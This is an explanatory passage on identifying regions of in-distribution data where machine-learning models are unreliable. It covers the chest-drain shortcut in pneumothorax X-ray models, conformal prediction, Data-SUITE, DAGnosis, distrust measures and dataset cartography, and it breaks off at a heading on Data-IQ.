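# Identifying reliable regions within a model's in-distribution data

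## Why a model can fail on data like its training data

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to examples, such as X-rays labelled with diagnoses, so that it can predict the answer for new cases. Its builders usually judge it by its average accuracy on examples they kept out of the fitting. That average can be high even when the model does badly on certain kinds of case, including cases from the same hospital and machines as the training examples. Identifying reliable regions means finding out which kinds of input similar to the training examples the model handles well, so that users can rely on it for those and turn to another method or a person for the rest.

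The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training examples. It describes roughly which kinds of case turn up and how often each does. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, such as a photograph of a frog given to a model that sorts cats from dogs. A region is a subset of possible inputs, such as those that match a rule ("patients over 70"), lie near one case, or form a cluster of similar cases. If the members share an attribute that a person can name, the region is also a slice. Reliability is how often the model is right in a region, and an ID error is a wrong prediction on an in-distribution input.

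### An average and the weak group inside it

A model might predict 9,000 of 10,000 in-distribution cases with 98% accuracy and the other 1,000 with 60%. It would get 8,820 + 600 = 9,420 right, an average of 94.2%. The 1,000 cases are a tenth of the data but would account for 400 of the 580 errors (69%). If accuracy on them fell to 50%, the average would drop by only one percentage point, to 93.2%, so anyone watching only the average would hardly notice.

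An OOD detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data, isn't designed to flag the weak 1,000. They come from the training distribution, so flagging them would count as a false alarm. A user who knew where the weak region was could reject the model's predictions there. The acceptance rate, the share of inputs on which the user keeps the model's prediction, would fall to 90%, and accuracy on the accepted inputs would rise to 98%.

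*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference formally. If f(x) is the model's prediction on input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. A perfect error monitor accepts exactly D_f, while a perfect OOD detector accepts exactly the in-distribution set, D_ID. The detector therefore accepts every ID error, meaning every input in D_ID but outside D_f. It also rejects correct predictions on inputs outside D_ID. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of the paper's networks was right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. A detector that rejected all the altered images as OOD would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

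The same researchers measured how much this matters. They used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then counted how many of the networks' errors it caught. In 18 experiments, the OOD images belonged to classes that the networks had never learned. The median share of errors caught was below 93%, so in at least half of these experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Even this figure overstates how useful such a detector is, because every prediction on an unknown class is wrong by definition and the detector catches all of those errors. The detector misses a larger share of errors when the data contains fewer such images, and it misses every error when the data is purely in-distribution. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore adopts a different standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones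 whatever distribution the input comes from.

Nobody can draw the border of D_ID exactly. For example, nobody can say how bright a photograph of a cat must become before it belongs to another distribution. By convention, researchers count the test split, the part of a dataset set aside for evaluation, as in-distribution. A model can also be wrong about data it was trained on. A network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set.

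### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A much-cited real case comes from radiology. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing neural network for CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present and scored the network on each group separately.

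The network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with drains and 0.77 on cases without. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. The network therefore put about 23 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order when there was no drain, and about 6 when there was one. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

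The overall figure looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. But the cases without drains matter more to a doctor, because a drain means that somebody has already found and treated the problem, while an untreated collapsed lung can threaten the patient's life. These cases were not OOD in any useful sense, since they made up a fifth of the positive cases in the same dataset. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the presence of unlabelled subsets that affect the model's performance and patients' outcomes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the available patient and scanner data, so developers cannot count on finding such subsets in their records.

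The gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the network used the drain. Treated lungs may be easier to recognise for some other reason, such as a larger collapse. A more recent experiment narrows this down. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large networks that developers first train on broad image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. They froze each network and trained one simple layer on top of it, using 4,758 films of which half showed a collapsed lung. Overall AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. They then took only the smallest quarter of the collapses, so that size was roughly equal, and measured sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model flags. With a chest tube in the picture it lay between 0.84 and 0.97. Without one it lay between 0.44 and 0.58. (A supplementary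 table labels the same figures AUC; the text and the chart give them as sensitivity.)

Retraining the whole network helped two of the eight models. On the films without tubes, MedImageInsight's sensitivity rose from 0.50 to 0.72 and Ark+'s from 0.48 to 0.59, while the other six models showed no significant gain. Li and colleagues describe the original scores as no better than random guessing, but sensitivity alone cannot show this because it does not account for false alarms. Missing about half of the small untreated collapses is still a poor result. Another of their tests supports the explanation that the models relied on drains. When asked to outline the collapsed area pixel by pixel, the models did badly whether or not a tube was present, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the tube rather than the edge of the lung.

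Other current models show gaps of very different sizes. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models trained on films paired with text. Five of them, including MedCLIP, did better on films with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall measure that suits rare conditions. But when Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's internal features, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller difference than in 2019. The size of the gap evidently depends on the measure and on how researchers adapt the model. The drain labels are also uncertain. An automatic classifier supplied them for films without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that the team inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled "no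 drain".

### Where weak regions come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate the causes. They split a model's expected error in a group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias is the loss from the gap between that best predictor and the typical model that a training method produces. Variance is the loss that arises because models fitted to different samples of training data differ from one another. (For right-or-wrong predictions, noise and variance carry weights that depend on whether the fitted models agree with the best predictor.) The split matters because the parts respond differently to more data. With n training examples, error in a group tends to follow the curve

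error(n) ≈ αn^(−β) + δ

where α, β and δ are constants for that group. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The constant δ, which holds the noise and any lasting bias, stays where it is.

More data helps most when a model fails because it had too few examples of some kind of case. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are less common, and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist rated as subtle. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding data on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model misses high earners more often among women than among men. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, that difference in miss rates fell by 40%. They extrapolated that even with unlimited data, the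 miss rates would still differ by about 0.04 and the false-alarm rates by about 0.08, so scarcity explained only part of the disparity.

A misleading correlation is harder to remove. In the films that Li and colleagues used, 1,753 of the 2,379 with a collapsed lung showed a chest tube, against 266 of the 2,379 without one. Judging by the tube alone would therefore give the right answer for 81% of the films. The correlation was even stronger in the eye images that *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* audited. Every image of diabetic retinopathy came from a source that stored pictures 1,024 pixels wide, while every image of the six other classes came from sources that used 512. A rule based on width alone gave the correct class for 11,221 of 11,223 images.

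Collecting more data in the same way reproduces the same correlation, so the shortcut still works. Data that break the correlation help, such as films of untreated collapsed lungs or films with a drain and no collapse. Experimenters also control the correlation to study remedies. For example, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of the positive cases contain a drain.

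Wrong labels can weaken a region that is neither rare nor confounded. MURA is a public set of bone and joint films labeled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reread a sample and found that the original labels had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. A model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative disease, although that was the most common of the three subgroups they examined, at 43%. The AUC was 0.98 on films with metal hardware, which made up only 11%, so rarity alone is a poor guide to where a model is weak. The researchers suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make labels taken from everyday practice least accurate for the mildest conditions. More data from the same reports would repeat the omission, so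 the remedy is to relabel the films. Wrong labels in the test set also make a region look weaker than it is, because correct predictions count as errors.

Finally, the classes may overlap. Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain age, education and occupation earn less than $50,000 and 30% earn more. A model that has only those three facts can do no better than predict "less" for all of them and be wrong 30% of the time. This error is noise in the sense of the formula, so only a new variable that distinguishes the two groups can reduce it, however many examples are added. Among managers and executives in the census task, the false negative rate was 41.2% for women and 15.7% for men. The difference was much smaller in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain less of the variation in pay for women in management, in which case more detailed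 job categories would help.

Telling overlap from the other causes is difficult because the best possible predictor is seldom available for comparison. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) concludes that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. One approximate method, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data, put the unavoidable error in the census task between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. These ranges are wide, but the lower bound for men is above the upper bound for women, so some of the difference in accuracy between men and women probably comes from the data rather than the model.

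### Confidence scores, calibration, embeddings and conformal prediction

Most methods for finding weak regions build on a few tools. One is a confidence score, a number that should be higher when a prediction is more likely to be right. A common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest is the score.

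Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 films a 0.8 probability of a collapsed lung, about 80 of them show one. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Sourget and colleagues found that MedCLIP and CheXzero, another of their six models, gave probabilities close to 0.5 but still achieved acceptable AUCs, because both models ranked the films in roughly the right order. Good overall calibration can also hide a weak region. In the example of the 10,000 cases, a program that attached a confidence of 0.942 to every prediction would be perfectly calibrated overall but would overstate the model's accuracy in the weak group by 34 points.

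An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, usually taken from inside a neural network. Similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together, so a program can measure the distance between images or texts and identify neighbourhoods and clusters. When Sourget and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and coloured the points by patient sex, they saw no pattern. Yet a small neural network could predict sex from MedCLIP's full embeddings with an AUC of 0.94. Embeddings can hold information that a two-dimensional plot does not show, so a plot without visible groups is weak evidence that no distinct group exists.

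Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into intervals, or into sets of classes, that contain the true value at a chosen rate. The term for how often they do so is coverage. The split version, which Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, use under the name inductive conformal prediction, works as follows for a model that predicts a number:

1. Divide the available data into a part for training and a part for calibration, and fit the model on the training part only.
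2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the true value.
3. Choose the tolerated miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it ε.
4. For a new input, predict as usual and report the interval from the prediction minus ε to the prediction plus ε.

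With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval. If that error is 4 units and the model predicts 20, the interval runs from 16 to 24. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of these places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so the interval contains the true value. This argument also holds for a poor model, which has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

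The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. Suppose the intervals contain the true value in 95% of cases in a strong region that makes up nine tenths of the data, and in 45% of cases in the weak tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. The basic method can easily produce this result because it gives every input an interval of the same width, which is too wide where the model is accurate and too narrow where it is not. Methods that adapt the width can reduce the difference in coverage, but without further assumptions none can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual input, for reasons that come up in auditing many groups at once.

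## Mapping prostate cancer records from the inputs alone

Data-SUITE, a method that Seedat and colleagues presented in 2022, picks out new records that fit the training records poorly. It does this without using labels or a trained model, whereas the radiologist who found the missed collapsed lungs had a trained network and its mistakes to look through. Data-SUITE works on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature, such as age. Its main test uses records of prostate cancer patients, with training records from the United States and new records from the United Kingdom. The task is to predict which patients die.

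Seedat and colleagues have two uses in mind. A dataset's owner may want to know which kinds of case the dataset represents badly, to collect more of them. A hospital that takes over a model from elsewhere may want to know which of its own patients' predictions to ignore. A map that uses no model can serve both purposes, and the hospital can keep it if it later replaces the model with another trained on the same data.

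### How Data-SUITE builds its intervals

Data-SUITE compresses each record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original values from the compressed version. Medical features tend to be related. For example, men with advanced prostate tumours often have high levels of PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood. The compressed version keeps the strongest of these relations, so the method can usually rebuild a record if its values go together in the normal way, and does worse if they do not. The procedure has five steps:

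1. Fit a copula to the training records and draw as many artificial records from it as there are real ones. A copula is a statistical model that describes how features depend on one another separately from how each one varies on its own. Add the artificial records to the real ones.
2. Put all features on a common scale and compress the records by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of features along which the records differ most. Keep half as many numbers as there were features.
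3. Set some records aside for calibration. On the rest, train one decision tree per feature to rebuild that feature from the compressed record.
4. Train another model per feature to predict how large the rebuilding error will be for a given record.
5. For each calibration record, divide the actual rebuilding error by the predicted one. Sort these ratios and take the one at the position that split conformal prediction prescribes for 95% coverage.

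The interval for feature i of record x is then

[l_i(x), r_i(x)] = g_i(f(x)) ± ε_i σ_i(x)

where f(x) is the compressed record, g_i(f(x)) is the rebuilt value, σ_i(x) is the predicted error and ε_i is the ratio from step 5. Because σ_i changes from record to record, the intervals are narrow where rebuilding is easy and wide where it is hard.

On their software page, Seedat and colleagues describe the copula as optional and note that it can enlarge a small dataset. It also lets a user run the later steps on artificial records alone, which helps when patient records are confidential.

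Two scores summarise the intervals of a record with d features. Inconsistency is the share of features whose recorded value falls outside its interval:

ν(x) = (1/d) Σ 1[x_i outside [l_i(x), r_i(x)]]

Here 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Uncertainty is the average width of the intervals, each divided by the range of its feature, from the lowest possible value a_i to the highest b_i:

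Δ(x) = (1/d) Σ (r_i(x) − l_i(x)) / (b_i − a_i)

Data-SUITE labels a record inconsistent if ν is above 0.5. It has no fixed threshold for Δ and instead sorts the records from most certain to most uncertain.

This example uses an invented patient with three features. The ranges in the table come from the American data, and the Gleason grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope.

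| Feature (range) | Recorded | Rebuilt | ε × σ | Interval | Inside? | Width ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (37 to 95) | 72 | 68 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 58 to 78 | yes | 20/58 = 0.34 |
| PSA (0 to 98) | 60 | 20 | 2.5 × 8 = 20 | 0 to 40 | no | 40/98 = 0.41 |
| Gleason grade (1 to 5) | 3 | 3.4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2.4 to 4.4 | yes | 2/4 = 0.50 |

One of the three features lies outside its interval, so ν = 0.33. Although the record's PSA is three times the rebuilt value, the record would count as inconsistent only if a second feature also fell outside its interval. The uncertainty is Δ = (0.34 + 0.41 + 0.50)/3 = 0.42, which means the intervals cover 42% of the possible range on average. Whether this is high depends on the uncertainty of the other patients' records.

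Seedat and colleagues defend the threshold of 0.5 by varying it. In all three of their real datasets, accuracy stayed flat at low thresholds and dropped at around 0.5. A user without labels for the new records cannot repeat this check.

### Tests on artificial and real data

The first test used artificial data, so the researchers knew which records they had altered. They drew 1,000 training records and 1,000 test records with three correlated features, and trained a linear regression to predict the third feature from the other two. Then they added random noise to some test records. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

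| Share of test records with noise | Unaltered data | All test records | 100 most certain | Inconsistent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.067 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.595 |
| 25% | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.889 | 0.197 | 2.322 |

With noise on a quarter of the records, the error on the inconsistent records was about 13 times the error on the 100 most certain ones. The best rival method that also examined the inputs had an error of 0.153 on its own 100 most certain records, and the best method that used the prediction's own uncertainty had an error of 0.220. Applying conformal prediction to the raw features, without first compressing them with PCA, raised the error from 0.122 to 0.396 and lowered coverage from 96% to 88%.

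However, the noisy records no longer followed the training distribution. The test therefore shows that Data-SUITE can separate altered records from intact ones, which OOD detectors are also designed to do. It gives little information about intact records that are difficult.

The real data covered prostate cancer, income and electricity prices. The American cancer registry SEER supplied 240,486 patients, 94% of whom survived. The researchers sampled 10,000 who had died and 10,000 who had not. They drew a smaller balanced sample from CUTRACT, a private British dataset, to make a test set of 2,000. The income task used the Adult census data, which also appeared in the work on group error rates, with 15,378 people for training and 14,784 for testing. The electricity task used half-hourly records of the Australian market to predict whether a price would rise or fall. Its training data ran from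 mid-1996 to early 1997, and its test data covered the period up to 1998. Every task used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

To score a ranking of the test records, Seedat and colleagues define the mean performance improvement (MPI):

MPI = average over p of [accuracy on the p most certain records − accuracy on the p most uncertain records], for p = 5%, 10%, …, 100%

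If the model is right on 80% of the most certain fifth and 65% of the most uncertain fifth, the difference at p = 20% contributes 0.15 to the score. At p = 100%, both groups are the whole test set, so the difference is zero. A random ranking scores about zero overall, and a negative score means the model did better on the records ranked as uncertain.

The other methods produce intervals in different ways. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network use probability theory to derive a spread of plausible values. A deep ensemble measures how much the predictions of several networks differ, and Monte Carlo dropout does the same with copies of one network that have random units switched off. Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly. The last row of the table uses maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two datasets.

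| Method | Prostate cancer, US to UK | Adult income | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-SUITE | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.005 |
| Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Conformal prediction alone | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Quantile regression | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
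| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.088 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

Data-SUITE scores highest on every dataset, but its margin varies widely. On the cancer data it scores 0.11 ± 0.015, compared with 0.08 ± 0.02 for the Bayesian neural network, so the ranges overlap. Its lead on the electricity data is clearer. The other methods are also inconsistent, and most of them score below zero on at least one dataset.

The MPI of 0.64 on the income data is harder to interpret. If a method ranked every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, the MPI would be 0.67 for a model that was right on half of the test records. For a model that was right on 85%, a common accuracy for this task, it would be only 0.40, because there would be too few errors to fill the uncertain groups. A score of 0.64 therefore requires an overall accuracy of roughly 40% to 60% and a nearly perfect ranking. An unusual split into training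 and test data could make accuracy that low, but the score would then reflect the split as much as the method.

Half of the patients in the cancer test set had died, whereas most patients in the full datasets survived, so neither the accuracies nor the gap between them would carry over directly to a clinic.

Seedat and colleagues also compared the uncertain British patients with their closest American counterparts. The two groups differed in PSA, treatment, tumour stage and number of other illnesses, although PSA levels looked alike across the two countries' whole populations. The certain British patients had less severe disease and closely resembled their American counterparts. Part of this contrast follows from the method, which picks out records that the American data describe badly. The contrast still gives a hospital specific differences to examine that a comparison of national averages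 would miss.

In the income data, the typical uncertain record described an older, married Black woman, and the typical certain record described a younger, single white man. In the electricity data, most uncertain records came from the later months, when consumption had changed. The researchers repeated the income test with three other kinds of model, including a neural network, and Data-SUITE ranked first each time. This supports the claim that one map can be used with several models, at least on that dataset.

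### A successor that follows the links between features

*DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, is the most direct later test of Data-SUITE. It criticizes the compression step. PCA blends all features, so one odd value can distort the reconstruction of the others. PCA may also discard the information that matters for a feature that depends on only two or three others.

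DAGnosis first uses the training data to learn a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of arrows without loops that shows which features depend directly on which others. For each feature, it then finds the Markov boundary, the smallest set of other features that contains all the information the rest of the record has about that feature. A conformal predictor uses only this set to build an interval for the feature's value. DAGnosis flags a record if any value falls outside its interval, so it widens each interval to limit false alarms. With 20 features and a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, each interval has to contain the true value 99.5% of the time.

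To test whether the methods could locate a fault, Huynh and colleagues generated data in which four features form a chain and altered only the last one. In the records each method flagged, DAGnosis marked an average of 1.05 features and Data-SUITE marked 3.48. This result contradicts Seedat and colleagues' argument that separate intervals let a user trace a problem to an individual feature. For the patient in the worked example, a wrongly entered PSA could also push age and Gleason grade outside their intervals.

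DAGnosis also detected altered records better, as measured by the F1 score (maximum 1), which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered records that are flagged. With 20 features, few links and nonlinear relations, DAGnosis scored 0.93 and Data-SUITE 0.75. The gap was smaller with linear relations (0.85 against 0.81) and larger with 100 features (0.79 against 0.49). The researchers generated all of these datasets from the kind of graph that DAGnosis looks for, which favours DAGnosis. It still led when they supplied a partly wrong graph, scoring 0.63 with 40 errors in a graph of 50 links.

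Since then, work on tables has focused on finding faulty data. *Tab-Shapley* (2025) ranks a table's rows and columns so that anomalies gather at the top. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) planted errors in ten datasets at three rates each, and its method had the best F1 score in 26 of the 30 combinations. Both count the errors or anomalies they find rather than predicting where a model will fail. Data-SUITE is still available, for example as a component of the software package CliMB.

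### Whether the flagged records are in-distribution

Seedat and colleagues present Data-SUITE as a way to find weak regions in ID data. To check that the records it flagged were not OOD, they ran four existing detectors on the same test records. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average, allowing for correlations. Isolation Forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. COPOD uses a copula to find values in the extreme tails, and SUOD combines several detectors. The records flagged by these detectors overlapped with those flagged by Data-SUITE by only 1% to 18%, and the detectors' average confidence scores for their flags were between 5% and 50%. The researchers concluded that the records flagged by Data-SUITE were unlikely to be OOD.

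The overlap is difficult to judge without knowing what chance would produce, which Seedat and colleagues do not state. If two methods each flagged a random tenth of the records, the other method would also flag 10% of the records that one flagged. An overlap of 10% would then mean that the methods were unrelated, and 2% that they flagged the same records less often than chance.

Detectors for tabular data are also far from perfect. *TaskBridge* (2026) compared several and reported an average AUC of 0.74 for the local outlier factor, a component of SUOD, and 0.76 for a simple nearest-neighbour detector. The absence of a flag from such a detector is therefore only weak evidence that a record is ID.

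Huynh and colleagues compared DAGnosis with outlier detectors more fairly by setting every method to flag the same number of records in the income data. DAGnosis also flagged between 35% and 45% of the records that these detectors flagged. Once the flagged records were removed, the income model was right on 70.1% of the remainder with DAGnosis, 68.9% with Isolation Forest, 67.9% with SUOD and 65.4% with COPOD. Isolation Forest, an ordinary outlier detector, came within about one percentage point of DAGnosis, which was designed for ID problems.

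Much of the disagreement is about what counts as OOD. Seedat and colleagues count a record as OOD if the training distribution could not have produced it. The range of PSA values among uncertain British patients overlaps with the American range, so on this view they are ID. Under the definition given at the start, a record is OOD if it comes from a different distribution, even if an identical record could have come from the training distribution. British patients come from a different population, so the entire British test set is OOD, including the patients whom Data-SUITE ranks as certain. The later electricity records are also OOD, because consumption had changed. So are the women whom Huynh and colleagues wanted to flag in the income data, because the training set contained only women who earned more than $50,000 and the test set added only women who earned less.

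The coverage guarantee also requires the calibration records and the new records to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but American patients followed by British ones are not, so nothing guarantees that 95% of British values fall inside their intervals. The calibration data also include the copula's artificial records, which follow only an estimate of the true distribution. In the artificial test, coverage stayed at 95% or above even when half of the records contained noise. However, this was observed on three bell-shaped features, and the researchers note that high coverage went together with intervals wider than necessary.

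Seedat and colleagues treat a value outside its interval as a hint that the record is unlikely to come from the training distribution, so the inconsistency score is closer to an OOD test carried out one feature at a time. The uncertainty score fits the claim about ID regions better. A rare subgroup can belong fully to the training distribution and still have wide intervals, because the trees had few examples of how its features relate.

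### Typical records with unpredictable outcomes

A model can fail on a record that passes both checks. Suppose 200 patients have almost the same age, PSA, stage and treatment, and 100 of them die. Their values are ordinary and go together in the usual way, so Data-SUITE would rebuild them accurately and rank them among the most certain. But the classes overlap, as they did for census respondents with the same age, education and occupation, and any model limited to these features would misclassify about half of the patients. A method that ignores outcomes cannot detect this overlap or wrong labels. The reverse mistake is also possible, because Δ weighs all features equally and can mark a record as uncertain because of a feature that has no bearing on the outcome.

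*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) also leaves the model out but uses the training labels. Its example is a judge who must decide on bail and receives a program's prediction that the defendant will reoffend. The judge needs to know whether the training data support a prediction for this person, and needs reasons to cite if they don't. The paper's distrust measures can provide two such reasons, that the training data contain too few similar cases (lack of representation) or that similar cases had different outcomes (lack of certainty).

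They illustrate this with an artificial task that has two features and two classes. The training points form a single elongated cloud, and a model trained on them is right on more than 90% of fresh points from the same distribution. Shahbazi and Asudeh then choose four new points:

| Point | Training points nearby | Labels of the neighbours | Strong distrust | Weak distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
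| q1 | few | agree | low | high |
| q2 | many | agree | low | low |
| q3 | few | agree | low | high |
| q4 | many | disagree | low | high |

The model was wrong about q1 and right about q3. Shahbazi and Asudeh attribute this to luck, since the model had seen hardly any data near either point. An OOD detector could flag both points, but it would have no basis for flagging q4, which is in the middle of the data, even though a prediction there is close to a guess. The 200 patients in the example above are like q4.

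To calculate the measures for a new case q, let P_o be the probability that q is an outlier and P_u the probability that it lies in an uncertain region. Strong distrust (SDT) requires both conditions, and weak distrust (WDT) requires at least one:

SDT(q) = P_o × P_u

WDT(q) = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

P_o depends on the distance from q to its k-th nearest training point. The method calculates the same distance for every training point and finds the share r of them whose distance is no larger than that of q. The user estimates what fraction of the data are outliers and how precise that estimate is. If the estimate is 20% with a standard deviation of 0.1, the border between normal points and outliers lies at a rank of about 0.8, and

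P_o = Φ((r − 0.8)/0.1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the paper's worked example, there are ten training points and k is 2. The second-nearest point to q is 0.286 away, and nine of the ten training points have a smaller distance to their own second-nearest neighbour. So r = 0.9 and P_o = Φ(1) = 0.84.

For two classes, P_u is the entropy of the neighbours' labels. If a share p of the k neighbours belongs to one class,

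P_u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

P_u is 0 when all neighbours have the same label and 1 when their labels split evenly. If the two neighbours in the worked example have the same label, P_u = 0, SDT = 0 and WDT = 0.84. If their labels differ, P_u = 1, SDT = 0.84 and WDT = 1.

These numbers are better read as scores than as probabilities. When one of ten neighbours has a different label, P_u is already 0.47, although a model that predicted the majority label would be right about nine times in ten if the neighbours are representative. The formulas are also valid only if P_o and P_u are independent, which Shahbazi and Asudeh assert without showing. In a sparse area, the nearest neighbours are more spread out, so they are more likely to straddle a border between classes. Sparse data and mixed labels would then occur together more often than the product of P_o and P_u implies.

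Shahbazi and Asudeh tested the measures on 60 artificial datasets and seven real ones, with tasks that included predicting house prices, altitudes, credit card defaults and income. They sorted test cases into bands by distrust and measured a model's errors in each band. Errors generally rose with distrust for both simple models and neural networks. In one artificial dataset, the F1 score was close to zero for cases with strong distrust between 0.5 and 0.6.

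Most of these tests mix the two sources of error. For the artificial data, the researchers spread test points evenly over the whole space, including areas with no training data. For most of the real datasets, they removed the outliers, divided the rest into training and test sets, and put the outliers back into the test set only. Errors may therefore rise with distrust largely because of P_o, which is in effect a nearest-neighbour OOD detector. The credit card test is closer to an ID test. The researchers divided a sample of 15,000 clients of one Taiwanese bank into 5,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with no outliers added, and errors still rose with distrust.

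A high score also does not correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. On a text task and a handwritten-digit task, the models' accuracy stayed above 95% throughout and hardly varied, so the researchers plotted only the false positive rate. A user would need some labelled test cases to find out how much accuracy drops at a given level of distrust.

Comparing neighbours' labels reveals overlapping classes and scattered labelling mistakes, but P_u is zero if every neighbour has the same wrong label. It is also zero where the neighbours agree but the model is too simple to fit their labels. Detecting errors of that kind requires information from the model, which methods such as Data-IQ collect during training.

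## Mapping training examples by how a model learns them

A model trained on the 200 patients with nearly identical records but different outcomes cannot be both confident and correct about all of them, so its probabilities reveal the overlap that Data-SUITE misses. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) sorts training data into regions using training dynamics, the record of a model's predictions on each example as training proceeds.

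They worked mostly on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's own label. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_E over E epochs, the map uses their mean and their spread:

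μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

Here are two invented examples over five epochs:

| Sentences and label | Probability of the label | μ | σ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man plays a guitar." "A man plays an instrument." (implies) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | easy |
| "A woman waits for a bus." "A woman is going to work." (neither) | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | ambiguous |

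For the bus example, the squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 and 0. Their average is 0.052, and the spread is the square root of that, 0.23. An example with a low mean and a small spread is hard, because the model keeps assigning a higher probability to a different label.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. Training on the most ambiguous third gave the best OOD accuracy of these subsets, matching or beating the full training set, and reduced ID accuracy only slightly. Training on the easiest third gave lower accuracy on both. Easy examples still mattered, because a model trained on too few examples, all of them ambiguous, could fail to learn at all. Many hard examples had wrong labels. When the researchers changed the labels of some easy examples and retrained the model, the mean probability of those examples fell.

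These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used RoBERTa, which has about 355 million parameters, far fewer than later language models. They also measured average accuracy after training on each region, not accuracy on new inputs that resemble that region.

### Why Data-IQ replaces the spread

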